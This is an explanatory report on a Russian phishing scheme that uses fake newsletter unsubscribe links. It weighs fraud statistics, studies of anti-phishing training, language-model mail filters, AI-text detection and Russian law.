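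DNSFilter's finding about unsubscribe links may not be right. The company blocks dangerous sites by checking the domain names that its customers' devices look up. A lookup shows which domain a device asked for but not what the person clicked, so DNSFilter must have inferred somehow that the person clicked an unsubscribe link. Its customers are also mostly organisations, whose mail filters may already have removed the worst emails.

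### What a single email can reveal

The Columbia study could estimate AI's share of spam because errors partly cancel out over hundreds of thousands of emails, which can't happen with a single message. In the invented example above, 3,200 of the 3,500 flagged emails were AI-written, so a flagged email had a 91% chance of being AI-written. If AI had written only 200 of the 10,000 emails, the same detector would have caught 160 of them and wrongly flagged 490 human ones, and the chance would have been 25%. The reliability of a flag on a single email therefore depends on how common AI text already is in that kind of mail.

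According to CybersecAsia, the researchers acknowledged the more basic limit that they could see an email's content but not how its sender had made it. A fraudster may ask a model for a draft and rewrite it, write a draft and have the model correct it, or copy a newsletter that an honest company produced with AI, and the finished emails can look much the same. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues noted that some of the real phishing emails in their comparison might also be AI-assisted if they dated from 2023 or later.

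Fraudsters occasionally leave part of a chatbot's reply in the text, such as its closing offer to make the text shorter. Labels in the code are a weaker clue. A mail service is more likely than a recipient to detect AI-written text because it can compare thousands of messages from one campaign. Whole paragraphs that change their wording between messages but keep their meaning suggest a language model more strongly than a random string in the subject line does.

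Irina has only one email from Zontograd, so she can't make that comparison. Based on the spam figures, a fraudster writing new advertising copy in 2026 would more likely than not use AI. The odds for a fake Russian newsletter are harder to estimate, because the fraudster may have copied the text.

None of the shares above was measured on Russian-language mail. Kaspersky, Mail.ru or Yandex could use the Columbia method to estimate the AI-written share of that mail, if they have kept enough Russian spam and marketing mail from before November 2022. They would need to test the detector separately on newsletters, because it is most likely to mistake human writing for AI text when the writing contains stock phrases and cheerful discount offers.

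## What Russian statistics and surveys show

Most fraud against Russians does not start with an email. In November 2024 the Bank of Russia, the country's central bank, surveyed 429,063 people about cyber fraud. Its brochure on the results, *Кибермошенничество* (2025), charts how fraudsters had tried to get people's money.

| How the fraudsters tried | Share |
|---|---|
| Phone call or text message | 45.6% |
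| Messaging apps | 15.7% |
| Social networks | 10.3% |
| Email | 7.7% |
| Access to a Gosuslugi account | 7.0% |
| Other, including phishing sites and fake QR codes | 13.7% |

The rows add up to 100%, so the Bank seems to have counted each attempt in only one row. The fake unsubscribe scheme would fit several, because it starts with an email, continues on a phishing site and may end weeks later with a phone call. A victim who lost money on that call would probably remember only the call. Email's real share of fraud is therefore likely to be higher than 7.7%, but it would have to be about six times that figure to rival the telephone's.

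The Bank repeated the survey for 2025 with nearly 460,000 people. According to the Bank of Russia's *Who is most vulnerable to cyber fraud* (2026), 29% of them had experienced cyber fraud, down five percentage points from a year earlier. Phone calls were still the main channel, but fraud through phishing links, fake QR codes and malware had increased. The Bank's announcement of the results gave no new share for email.

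### Who receives fraudulent emails

Another survey measures a type of fraud closer to the Russian scheme. HSE University's *Россияне все чаще сталкиваются с угрозами кибербезопасности* (2026) analyses data from Rosstat, the state statistics service, on internet users aged 15 and over. In 2025, 12.1% of them received fraudulent letters asking for passport details, bank card details or similar information, which is similar to what Shcherbachenko said the form asks for. Spam reached 44.7% of users, and 4.9% ended up on fake sites.

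Rosstat's figure for fraudulent letters in 2024, 11.3%, is hard to reconcile with the Bank's survey. In that survey, 34% of people had met cyber fraud that year, and if 7.7% of them had met it by email, that is under 3% of everyone asked. The most likely explanation is the wording. The Bank's chart covers attempts to get at people's money, and someone who deletes a suspicious email may not count it as one. The Russian word for "letters" may also have led some people to include messages that arrived in other ways.

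The share of people who received fraudulent letters rose from 3.0% in 2022 to 9.9% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The timing is weak evidence that AI caused the increase, because reports of ordinary spam also rose sharply that year, from 26.2% to 35.9%. The share receiving fraudulent letters then grew by only about two points in two years, while language models improved greatly. More public talk about fraud could also explain part of the 2023 increase, because people have to recognise a fraudulent letter before they can report it.

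This is a particular problem for the false unsubscribe link. Irina will tell Rosstat that she received spam whether she deletes the fake Zontograd newsletter or fills in the form and never discovers the trick. She would mention a fraudulent letter only if she noticed the trick.

HSE also cites Kaspersky for the claim that about one in nine emails (11%) to the company's users carries an unwanted or potentially malicious attachment. That would be a very high rate for an ordinary inbox. HSE gives this figure as the reason Russia ranks second in the world after China, so 11% may instead be Russia's share of the bad attachments that Kaspersky found worldwide.

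There is much less data on how well Russians recognise phishing. In www1.ru's *The main cyber threat of 2025 has been named* (2025), Igor Lyapunov, head of the security company Solar, cited research finding that more than 60% of Russians understood well how important protection is. People who understand this may still enter their phone number in a politely worded form. Rosstat found that 32% of internet users had anti-spam filters on their devices in 2025, up from 18.2% in 2021, but large mail services filter spam for everyone, so these figures partly reflect how many people know about filters. Neither the Bank nor HSE reported how many people use unsubscribe links or what they expect to find behind them.

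### Police records and bank reports

RIA Novosti's *В России две трети IT-преступлений в 2026 году составили мошенничества* (2026) cites interior ministry data showing that police recorded 322,000 crimes involving information technology from January to August 2026, 32% fewer than a year earlier. Remote thefts and frauds made up 217,500 of them, compared with almost 300,000 in the same months of 2025. Over the first nine months, remote fraud fell by 28.9% and remote theft by 19.5%, according to a ministry statement carried by ComNews.

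The Bank of Russia instead counts transfers made without the customer's voluntary consent, including those that a fraudster tricked the customer into making. It relies on reports from banks and other payment companies. The figures for the past five quarters come from its *Banks prevent theft of ₽3.5 trillion in 2025 Q3* (2025), two of its later releases for the first half of 2026, and Kalinina's *Мошенники похитили у россиян 7,2 млрд руб. за квартал* (2026).

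| Quarter | Fraudulent transactions | Roubles stolen |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 460,100 | 8.2 billion |
| October to December 2025 | 541,200 | 7.9 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 495,800 | 7.4 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 458,700 | Just under 7.4 billion |
| July to September 2026 | 477,400 | 7.2 billion |

Police records show a steep fall, while banks report slightly more thefts than a year ago and about 12% less money lost. One reason for the difference is that reporting fraud to a bank has become easier. Since October 2025, large banks have had to let customers report it in their mobile apps, and the Bank of Russia's *Review of Authorised Frauds* notes that many of the people who do so lost small sums and had never gone to the bank or the police before. In 2026, the monthly number of fraudulent transactions reported by banks was almost six times the number of remote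 thefts and frauds recorded by police. Part of that gap exists because one fraud can involve several transfers, but many victims are evidently missing from the police figures.

The amounts of money differ in the opposite direction. The interior ministry put losses from remote theft in Moscow alone at 33 billion roubles for the first nine months of 2026, Vedomosti reported. The Bank's total for the whole country in the same period is about 22 billion, so the two bodies must be measuring different losses. Cash probably explains much of the difference. The Bank describes fraudsters who persuade people to hand over their savings in person, and police would count that money even though no fraudulent transfer took place.

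If Irina loses only her data, the Bank's loss figures will not include her, because she has made no transfer. The police figures could include her, since about 75,000 of the 322,000 recorded crimes remain after subtracting thefts, frauds and roughly 29,000 drug crimes, and a complaint about stolen personal data might be among them. But Irina would have to know about the theft to report it, and she thinks she only unsubscribed from some adverts.

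If a fraudster later uses her details to steal money, the theft may appear in both series, but nothing would connect it to the newsletter. The Bank classifies losses by payment method, such as card, bank account or the Faster Payments System, not by how the fraudster reached the victim. A modest campaign would also be too small to detect in the totals. If the scheme had caused 1,000 thefts between July and September 2026, they would have made up 0.2% of that quarter's transactions, while the total changes by several per cent from one quarter to the next.

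According to the Bank of Russia's *Antifraud measures* (2026), most malware attacks on companies in the first quarter of 2026 began with emails that tricked employees into downloading files. Thefts from companies are rare but large. That quarter's figures work out at an average of about 700,000 roubles per fraudulent transaction for companies and 14,000 for individuals. Email may therefore account for a larger share of the money stolen than of the cases, though mostly through attacks that have little in common with fake newsletters.

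### Counting phishing sites

Counts of phishing sites are relevant because the personal data form is a web page, but the Bank of Russia's total for 2025 probably includes many sites that were not phishing. Its *Обзор основных типов компьютерных атак в финансовой сфере в 2025 году* (2026) gives 38,418 phishing sites sent for blocking. That is exactly the sum of two totals in the *Review of Authorised Frauds*: 37,416 resources blocked through the Prosecutor General's Office and 1,002 reported to domain registrars. The *Review* states that only 43% of the resources the Bank had blocked were phishing sites. The rest were pyramid schemes and unlicensed financial businesses, so the number of phishing sites was probably nearer 16,000.

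Those phishing sites mostly copied well-known banks and investment companies. The count could easily miss a form that imitates an umbrella shop, even though the Bank of Russia considers sites that imitate commercial companies part of the costliest schemes against individuals in 2025. According to the Bank's data, the number of phishing domains it sent for blocking dropped from 2,863 in the first quarter of 2026 to 266 in the second. Fraudsters surely did not abandon nine-tenths of their sites in three months, so either the Bank changed what it looks for or fraudsters moved away from imitating banks, as BI.ZONE also suggested in July.

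### From pressure to trust

In June 2026 CNews published the findings of a review of first-quarter fraud schemes. The review came from a centre at Kiberdom, a Russian cybersecurity hub. The centre studies AI and social engineering, which means manipulating people rather than breaking into computers. Its experts analysed aggregated data from telecom operators, banks, other businesses and security companies, and concluded that fraudsters were moving from pressuring people to winning their trust.

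A fake newsletter fits this shift well because it threatens nobody, but the evidence only loosely supports the July warnings. "Aggregated data" could mean almost anything from call records to staff impressions, and CNews didn't report what share of schemes relied on pressure or trust, so readers can't tell how large the shift was. The AI figures concern video. Dialog Regiony, an organisation that tracks false content, found more than 160 deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) from the start of 2026, twice as many as in the same period of 2025. The share of videos generated from text prompts rose from 17% in 2025 to 51% in the first quarter of 2026. The experts said that WormGPT and FraudGPT, chatbots sold to criminals, help write the scripts. These chatbots can also write newsletters, but the published figures don't include emails.

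*AI Goes Dark Side* (www1.ru, 2026) gives one other Russian figure on AI. The monitoring centre of a company called Spikatel found AI tools in about 16% of attacks on the financial sector from January to April 2026. This figure covers attacks on banks and similar firms, not emails to shoppers. It is far below KnowBe4's figures for phishing, probably because the two companies define AI use differently. The Bank of Russia expected that attacks with AI might become more common in 2026 because they are highly automated and need little technical skill, and it named mass mailings of phishing links as one use.

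Fraudsters also still use pressure, and the Bank described a scheme from 2025 that uses both approaches in turn. Someone calls claiming to be from a delivery service, flower shop or restaurant about an order or a gift, and asks for a code from a text message to confirm it. When the victim reads out the code, the call drops and a recorded voice says the caller was a fraudster. The victim then gets a text message warning of an attempt to take out a loan in their name or hack their Gosuslugi account, with a number to call. The people who answer persuade the frightened victim to "protect" their savings by transferring them or handing over cash.

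The friendly call works because nothing in it frightens the victim; the frightening part of the scam comes later. An unsubscribe form could replace that call or supply the names and phone numbers for it.

### What fraudsters do with the details

Scammers can use a person's name, phone number and email address to make their next approach more convincing, though these details alone won't get them into a bank account. A caller might greet Irina by her full name and mention her recent request to leave Zontograd's mailing list, which she believes only the shop could know about. The caller might then say that the request has failed and ask her to read out a confirmation code. The details can also be used in further phishing emails, as Sheikin mentioned.

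The code might be for Gosuslugi. In www1.ru's *Be vigilant* (2025), Stanislav Kuznetsov, a deputy chairman of the state-controlled bank Sberbank, listed obtaining data by deception to steal Gosuslugi accounts among the three most common fraud schemes. In the Bank of Russia's 2024 survey, victims' most common action was following a link from fraudsters (18.9%). Others included disclosing codes from Gosuslugi messages (11.2%), typing card details into a site (7.6%), and entering personal data such as passport details on a website (6.2%). The false unsubscribe form therefore asks people to do things that Russian victims already do fairly often, whatever brings them to the page.

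Loans can make a victim's losses much larger than their savings. Borrowed money made up 37% of the sum stolen at large banks in 2024, up from 25% in 2023, according to the Bank's brochure. Passport details may help a fraudster apply for a loan in someone else's name, but fraudsters also persuade victims to take out loans themselves, which requires only a phone number and a convincing story. Since March 2025 Russians have been able to block new loans in their name through Gosuslugi, which should make a stolen passport number somewhat less useful.

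### What a form adds to 4.5 billion leaked records

Fraudsters can already get many of these details without a form. The more than 4.5 billion stolen records that Sostav cited from InfoWatch equal about 30 for every resident of Russia, but some people may appear hundreds of times and others not at all. One shop may hold a record for each of Irina's orders, a delivery firm may hold the same address, and criminals often combine old leaks and sell them as new. The total also doesn't show how many records contain a phone number that still works.

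For many Russians, a form that asks only for name, phone and email probably collects little that isn't already for sale. The fraudsters must already have the email address to send the newsletter. But a leaked record may be years old, whereas Irina has typed in her current number. The form also links that number to an email address she reads, and possibly to a passport or card. Without the form, criminals would have to match those details across several leaks and would make mistakes.

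People who fill in the form are also more likely to comply. Suppose a fraudster makes 1,000 calls (the numbers here are invented). In an old leak, 500 phone numbers still belong to the person named, and 1% of those people fall for the story, which makes five victims. Among people who filled in the form, 950 numbers are correct and 3% fall for the story, because everyone on the list has already given personal details to a stranger. That makes about 28 victims. If calls cost almost nothing, the fraudster can call more numbers from a larger leak instead, so the form is most valuable to a gang that pays people to talk to victims.

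Newly leaked data may also be getting scarcer in some places. The Bank of Russia reported that the number of large leaks at financial companies fell in 2025, although attackers turned to their contractors. If shops and delivery firms began to guard their data better, the lists fraudsters already have would slowly go out of date, and fraudsters would have more reason to ask people for their details directly.

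## Trials of training, filters and rules

The men who described the scheme in July also advised people to avoid it by checking the sender's address, ignoring links in suspicious emails, entering no data, marking the email as spam and going to the company's own site. None of them cited a trial of this advice. But we can work out what happens when Irina follows each piece, and researchers have run large experiments on training people to resist phishing.

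### Which advice stops which email

A fake newsletter can come from a spoofed Zontograd address, a lookalike domain or the chain's hijacked account at a mailing service. The table covers the case where the email has reached Irina's inbox.

| Advice | Spoofed address | Lookalike domain | Hijacked mailing service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the sender's address | Fails, because the address is correct | Works if she knows the real one | Fails, because the address is correct |
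| Ignore links in suspicious emails | Works only if something else looks wrong | Works only if something looks wrong | Works only if something else looks wrong |
| Enter no data | Stops the form | Stops the form | Stops the form |
| Mark the email as spam | Works | Works | Works, but counts against Zontograd |
| Go to the company's own site | Works | Works | Works |

Checking the address is the weakest advice because it catches only one of these three versions. It also works when the email comes from an unrelated firm's hijacked account, as long as Irina looks beyond the display name.

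The advice about links depends on the email looking suspicious. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, sent one simulated phishing email to each of 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. They graded the emails for difficulty on a scale from NIST, the US standards institute, based on visible clues, such as spelling mistakes and odd links, and on how well the subject fits the mail the recipient normally gets. The click rate was 7.0% for the easy emails and 15.0% for the hard ones. The hard emails had fewer clues and more familiar subjects, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. A copy of a real newsletter would probably count as hard on both grounds.

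Entering no data is better advice because it still works after Irina has clicked. People do seem to stop between clicking and entering data. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) reports a click rate of 12.5% in simulated phishing at a large research university. In the campaigns that asked for login details, only 3.0% of recipients submitted them. The gap is only a rough guide, because the two figures cover different sets of campaigns and people may guard a password more carefully than a phone number. The advice doesn't help if the link downloads malicious software, as Nazarenko said some do. It also needs a small exception, because a genuine unsubscribe page may ask for an email address.

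Marking the email as spam with the mail program's own button keeps Irina off the fraudster's page, and it can protect other people too. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (*Phishing in Organizations*, 2021) ran a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company. They found that staff reports revealed new phishing campaigns quickly and that people kept reporting over long periods. Rozema and Davis tested combinations of emails and training groups, and in 36% to 55% of them someone reported the email before anyone clicked.

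A large mail service could use complaints in the same way, but complaints about newsletters are harder to interpret because people also press the junk button on real adverts that bore them. A few hundred complaints about Zontograd would therefore look normal. If the fraudsters have hijacked Zontograd's account, the complaints may also push the chain's genuine mail into junk folders, although that might be how it discovers the break-in.

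Going to the company's own site is reliable if Irina types the address or uses a saved bookmark, since a search might lead her to a lookalike. If she never had an account there, she may find nowhere to unsubscribe. Deleting the email, which Sheikin also suggested, takes much less effort and is just as safe.

### The case for training

Most trials of anti-phishing training take place at work, where an employer can send simulated phishing to everyone and require them to take a course. The most encouraging recent result comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees through 2024. They worked at 20 companies owned by one European group and received over 13,000 simulated phishing emails based on 31 templates, at most one a month each. Anyone who clicked a bad link, opened an attachment or submitted information had to complete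 a short course before resuming normal work.

In January, before the mandatory follow-up courses began, employees took an unsafe action on 8.5% of the emails. By the last quarter, the rate had settled at about 4.2%. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about a quarter of the people who fell for an email. This fits the idea that training helps, though new employees also know less about what a normal email from their employer looks like.

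The study had no untrained control group, which makes the fall hard to interpret. A template that imitated a notification from the project software Jira fooled 36% of recipients, while a delivery notice fooled nobody. If the later months had weaker templates, the rate would have fallen without any training. Employees may also have learned to expect a monthly test. The template closest to a marketing email, "Black Friday Deals", fooled only 1.6%, but it posed as a message from inside the company.

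Tóth and colleagues also wrote that employees who failed a test and completed the course were 70% less likely to repeat the mistake. The figure seems to come from the share of people who fell for only one email, which doesn't measure a reduction in risk. Across the year, employees fell for 5.1% of the emails. Even without training, someone with that average risk would have a 77% chance of falling for none of the next five emails (0.949⁵ = 0.77).

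### The case against relying on it

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, included a control group, which the European study lacked. It analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider, between January and October 2023. The organisation assigned employees at random to five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an error page, while those in the other groups who clicked saw one of four kinds of lesson.

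The trained groups clicked on phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. A fraudster could more than offset this by choosing a better story. An email about enrolling in staff benefits had a click rate of 7.6%, while one about holiday policy reached 30.8%. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. The compulsory annual security course did not noticeably help either. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier.

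Interactive lessons, which made people answer questions about an example email, had the best result in the study. People who completed at least one had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who received such lessons but never finished one. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues pointed out that finishing a lesson that only had to be read showed no such benefit, which suggests that the interactive lesson itself helped. But an interactive lesson takes more effort, so finishing one may also be a stronger sign that a person is careful.

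Other large trials also cast doubt on training. Rozema and Davis tested video lectures with and without interactive exercises and found no significant effect on clicks from either, though their untrained group was small. Lain and colleagues found that lessons shown after a click could make employees more susceptible. According to Cybersecurity Dive, researchers at Leiden University analysed 69 studies in 2024 and concluded that training clearly improves knowledge and attitudes but barely changes behaviour.

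This difference between knowledge and behaviour makes quiz results poor evidence. In *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), 18 students who spent half an hour on the researchers' own training program then averaged 93% on a quiz, compared with 85% for 18 students who used a commercial course and 82% for 15 with no training. The students knew they were answering questions about phishing, whereas Irina thinks she is dealing with adverts.

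Hydari and colleagues studied what employees did after they clicked on a simulated email and saw a lesson. Their records covered 17 campaigns and 19,341 employees from June 2016 to February 2020. Employees who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. This might mean that the lesson failed, or just that some people click more than others.

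To separate these explanations, the researchers adjusted for lasting differences between employees and for each person's history of clicks and reports. They concluded that a click followed by a lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. At the lower estimate, lasting differences between people would account for more than 85% of the apparent effect. Even that estimate is above zero, so clicking and then getting a lesson did not make people safer on average. Hydari and colleagues suggested that clicking without real consequences may embolden people.

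The increase almost disappeared when the page urged people to report phishing and also either appealed to emotion or gave a simple rule of thumb. The increase was largest when the next email used the same persuasive tactics as the last, so employees were not learning to recognise even a trick they had just fallen for. The records end before ChatGPT's release, but the problem does not depend on whether a person or AI wrote the emails.

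Training therefore has some value, but employers shouldn't rely on it, and most of Zontograd's customers have no employer to train them about newsletters. Public warnings may work mainly as reminders. According to Ho and colleagues, Lain's group later found that training worked no better than emails warning employees about the consequences of failing another test. Ho and colleagues also cited a study in which the benefit of a single session disappeared after a month. If the effect of warnings fades as quickly, Sheikin has some reason to repeat his.

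Ho and colleagues suggested spending the money on technical protection instead, such as physical security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. These work well against fake login pages but would do little against a form that collects Irina's name and phone number, which she can type from memory.

### Filters that read the whole email

A mail filter can act before Irina sees the newsletter. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) tested how well two language models sort mail into phishing, spam and valid messages. Rebeka Tóth also led the study of the 20 companies. The researchers took 3,300 real emails and had a language model write six new versions of each, for a total of 23,100. Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro then sorted them twice, first using only the subject and text, then also using the sender, links and names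 of any attachments.

| Result | Qwen, text only | Qwen, all data | Gemini, text only | Gemini, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails passed as valid | 1,190 | 882 | 33 | 13 |
| Share of spam recognised | 25.1% | 19.1% | 28.7% | 24.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 68.8% | 68.4% | 73.3% | 73.1% |

The extra data helped both models catch phishing. It also reduced the number of valid emails that Gemini wrongly labelled as phishing from 398 to 215. But both models became worse at recognising spam, mostly because they labelled more of it as valid, so overall accuracy hardly changed. For Irina this is a good trade-off, since an unwanted advert does much less harm than a form that asks for her data.

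The benefit may not carry over to every version of the scheme. Most of the original emails came from old public collections with incomplete link and attachment data, so the researchers used a language model to fill in the gaps. They allowed only invented or lookalike domains in the AI-made phishing emails, while spam and valid mail could use real company domains. They assumed sender authentication would catch phishing from official domains. The test therefore covers lookalike domains, but not a spoofed email that gets past authentication or a hijacked mailing account. In those cases, a correct sender address could make a filter more likely to accept the email.

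A fake newsletter is also hard to classify because it imitates the kind of mail that the models sorted least accurately. The researchers acknowledged that even people disagree about whether an advert is spam. A model might correctly label the email as an advert but fail to detect that the unsubscribe link is dangerous.

Qu and colleagues built a tool called EmailKnight that checks the results of sender authentication and looks for mismatches between the sender's address and the reply address. It also looks for shortened links, links that display one address and open another, and phrases that pressure the reader, such as "urgent action required". In a test with batches of 100 emails, it gave the four types of phishing average risk scores of 4 to 7 and harmless mail a score of 2.

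The researchers generated the test emails with an automated script, so these scores are weak evidence of how the tool would handle real mail. Some of its checks would also miss the Russian scheme, because a polite newsletter contains no threats and an "unsubscribe" link displays no web address to compare with its destination. Comparing the link's domain with the sender's would cause false alarms, because many honest companies send their links through a mailing service.

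A more promising check would be to open the link and read the form. A request for passport details on an unsubscribe page is much stronger evidence of fraud than anything in the advert. But fraudsters can try to detect a filter and show it a harmless page.

### Why a filter shouldn't look for AI text

One possible defence against the AI-written emails Shcherbachenko warned about is to block them. Eze and Shamir (2024), in *Analysis and prevention of AI-based phishing email attacks*, had a chatbot write 865 phishing emails and compared them with three older collections of mail: internal Enron emails, Nigerian scam letters, and a set of ordinary and spam emails from the early 2000s. They reported up to about 99% accuracy in telling the AI-written emails from the older mail.

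None of the honest emails in that comparison was written by AI, so the experiment could not show whether the programs would mistake an honest AI-written email for phishing. The honest and AI-written emails also covered different subjects. Of the 100 AI-written emails the researchers read, 84 asked people to verify or update an account or reported suspicious activity. Some of the programs relied on vocabulary, so they may have learned to recognise account warnings rather than AI writing. Marketing emails, such as a raincoat newsletter, differ from both account warnings and Enron memos.

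The larger problem is that honest companies use the same models to write their marketing. As an invented example, suppose a mail service receives 10,000 newsletters, of which 10 are fake, and AI wrote all the fakes and half of the 9,990 honest ones. A perfect AI-text detector would flag the 10 fakes and 4,995 honest newsletters, so only about one in 500 flagged emails would be a fraud. Real detectors also make mistakes, but improving them wouldn't solve this problem, because they detect AI text rather than fraud.

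Such a filter would also miss a fraudulent email copied from a newsletter that a person wrote. In the test by Toth and colleagues, AI wrote emails in all three categories, so knowing that a model wrote an email would not have shown whether it was phishing. Even when the rewording across thousands of emails suggests that a language model wrote them, a new website that they all link to would be a better reason to block them.

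### What Russian law can reach

Article 18 of Russia's advertising law requires distributors to have Irina's consent to send her adverts and to stop at once when she asks, which is the right the fake button appears to offer. FAS says in its leaflet that the distributor is liable for advertising without consent. The law works against Zontograd, which has a registered address and something to lose. A fraudster breaks the same article, but the authorities would have to find them first, and a penalty for unwanted advertising is unlikely to deter someone already committing fraud.

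The personal data law also mainly governs identifiable organisations. It forbids them to collect more data than their stated purpose requires, so a real shop that demanded a passport number to unsubscribe someone would very probably break the law. Since 30 May 2025, a company that leaks the data of more than 100,000 people has faced a fine of 10 million to 15 million roubles. For a repeated leak, the fine can be 1% to 3% of annual revenue. These penalties may make companies guard their customer lists better, which would leave fraudsters with fewer fresh addresses.

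Criminal law applies to the fraudsters themselves, but police have to identify them before they can be jailed. Article 159 of the Criminal Code covers fraud. Article 272.1, in force since December 2024, makes it a crime to collect, store, use or pass on digital personal data obtained illegally. The basic offence carries up to four years in prison, and members of an organised group can face up to ten. It can apply to someone who buys a stolen list as well as to the person who stole it, and its wording seems broad enough to include details collected through a false form.

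Several Russian bodies proposed in 2026 to make the use of AI an aggravating circumstance, which would allow heavier sentences. Argumenty i Fakty reported on 25 June that the Investigative Committee, which handles serious crimes, wanted to add it to Article 63 of the Criminal Code. A narrower bill had reached the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, by 19 July. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that it covered AI-made video, audio, images and other audiovisual material that imitates a person's words or actions or shows an invented person. The bill would therefore not apply to the text of a fake newsletter. RB.ru reported on an interior ministry proposal that concerned libel, unlawful access to information and malicious software.

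The idea was still under discussion on 25 September, when Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported Sheikin's view. He thought deliberately using AI to increase the scale of a crime could count as aggravating, but that the law would need to define the conditions precisely. His criterion would suit mass phishing better than the July bill would. It would be hard to apply to an email, because investigators would probably need the fraudster's computer or chat history to prove that AI was used, and by then they would already have caught the fraudster. Many offenders are also abroad, as the lawyer Andrei Knyazev told Vesti.ru on 31 July.

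Russia also has a general law on AI, which the Duma passed on 8 July. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) describes it as a framework of only 13 articles whose main duties concern large foundation models, the general-purpose systems that other AI products run on. According to the University of Oxford's *Russia*, a guide to AI in the country's justice system, the law was to take effect on 1 September 2026 and left rules for particular sectors to later legislation. It is therefore unlikely to do much about people who use ordinary chatbots to write false adverts.

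The measures most likely to help Irina would work without identifying who sent the email. In June 2026 Russia adopted a second package of measures against cyber fraud, most of which take effect in March 2027. *Антифрод 2.0*, a summary by the law firm Pepeliaev Group, covers new duties for banks, telephone companies and online platforms but mentions neither email nor AI. Telephone companies will have to look for numbers with signs of fraud, suspend service to them and report them to a state database, which banks will use to check transfers. Suspending service could stop the phone call that follows the form.

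The package will also require a telephone company to compensate a customer if its failure to act on a fraudulent number led to a theft. The victim must apply within 10 working days, and police must have opened a criminal case. Pepeliaev Group doubted that victims could easily prove their claims, because most of the evidence is in the telephone company's systems. The Bank of Russia (2026) explained on 9 June that banks will have a separate duty to repay money stolen through malicious software in their apps. However, a form that only collects data doesn't involve such software.

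If Irina types her card number into the form and the fraudsters use it without calling or texting her, the telephone company will owe her nothing. It also won't owe her anything if they call her through a messaging app, because the new duty to compensate does not cover messaging services.
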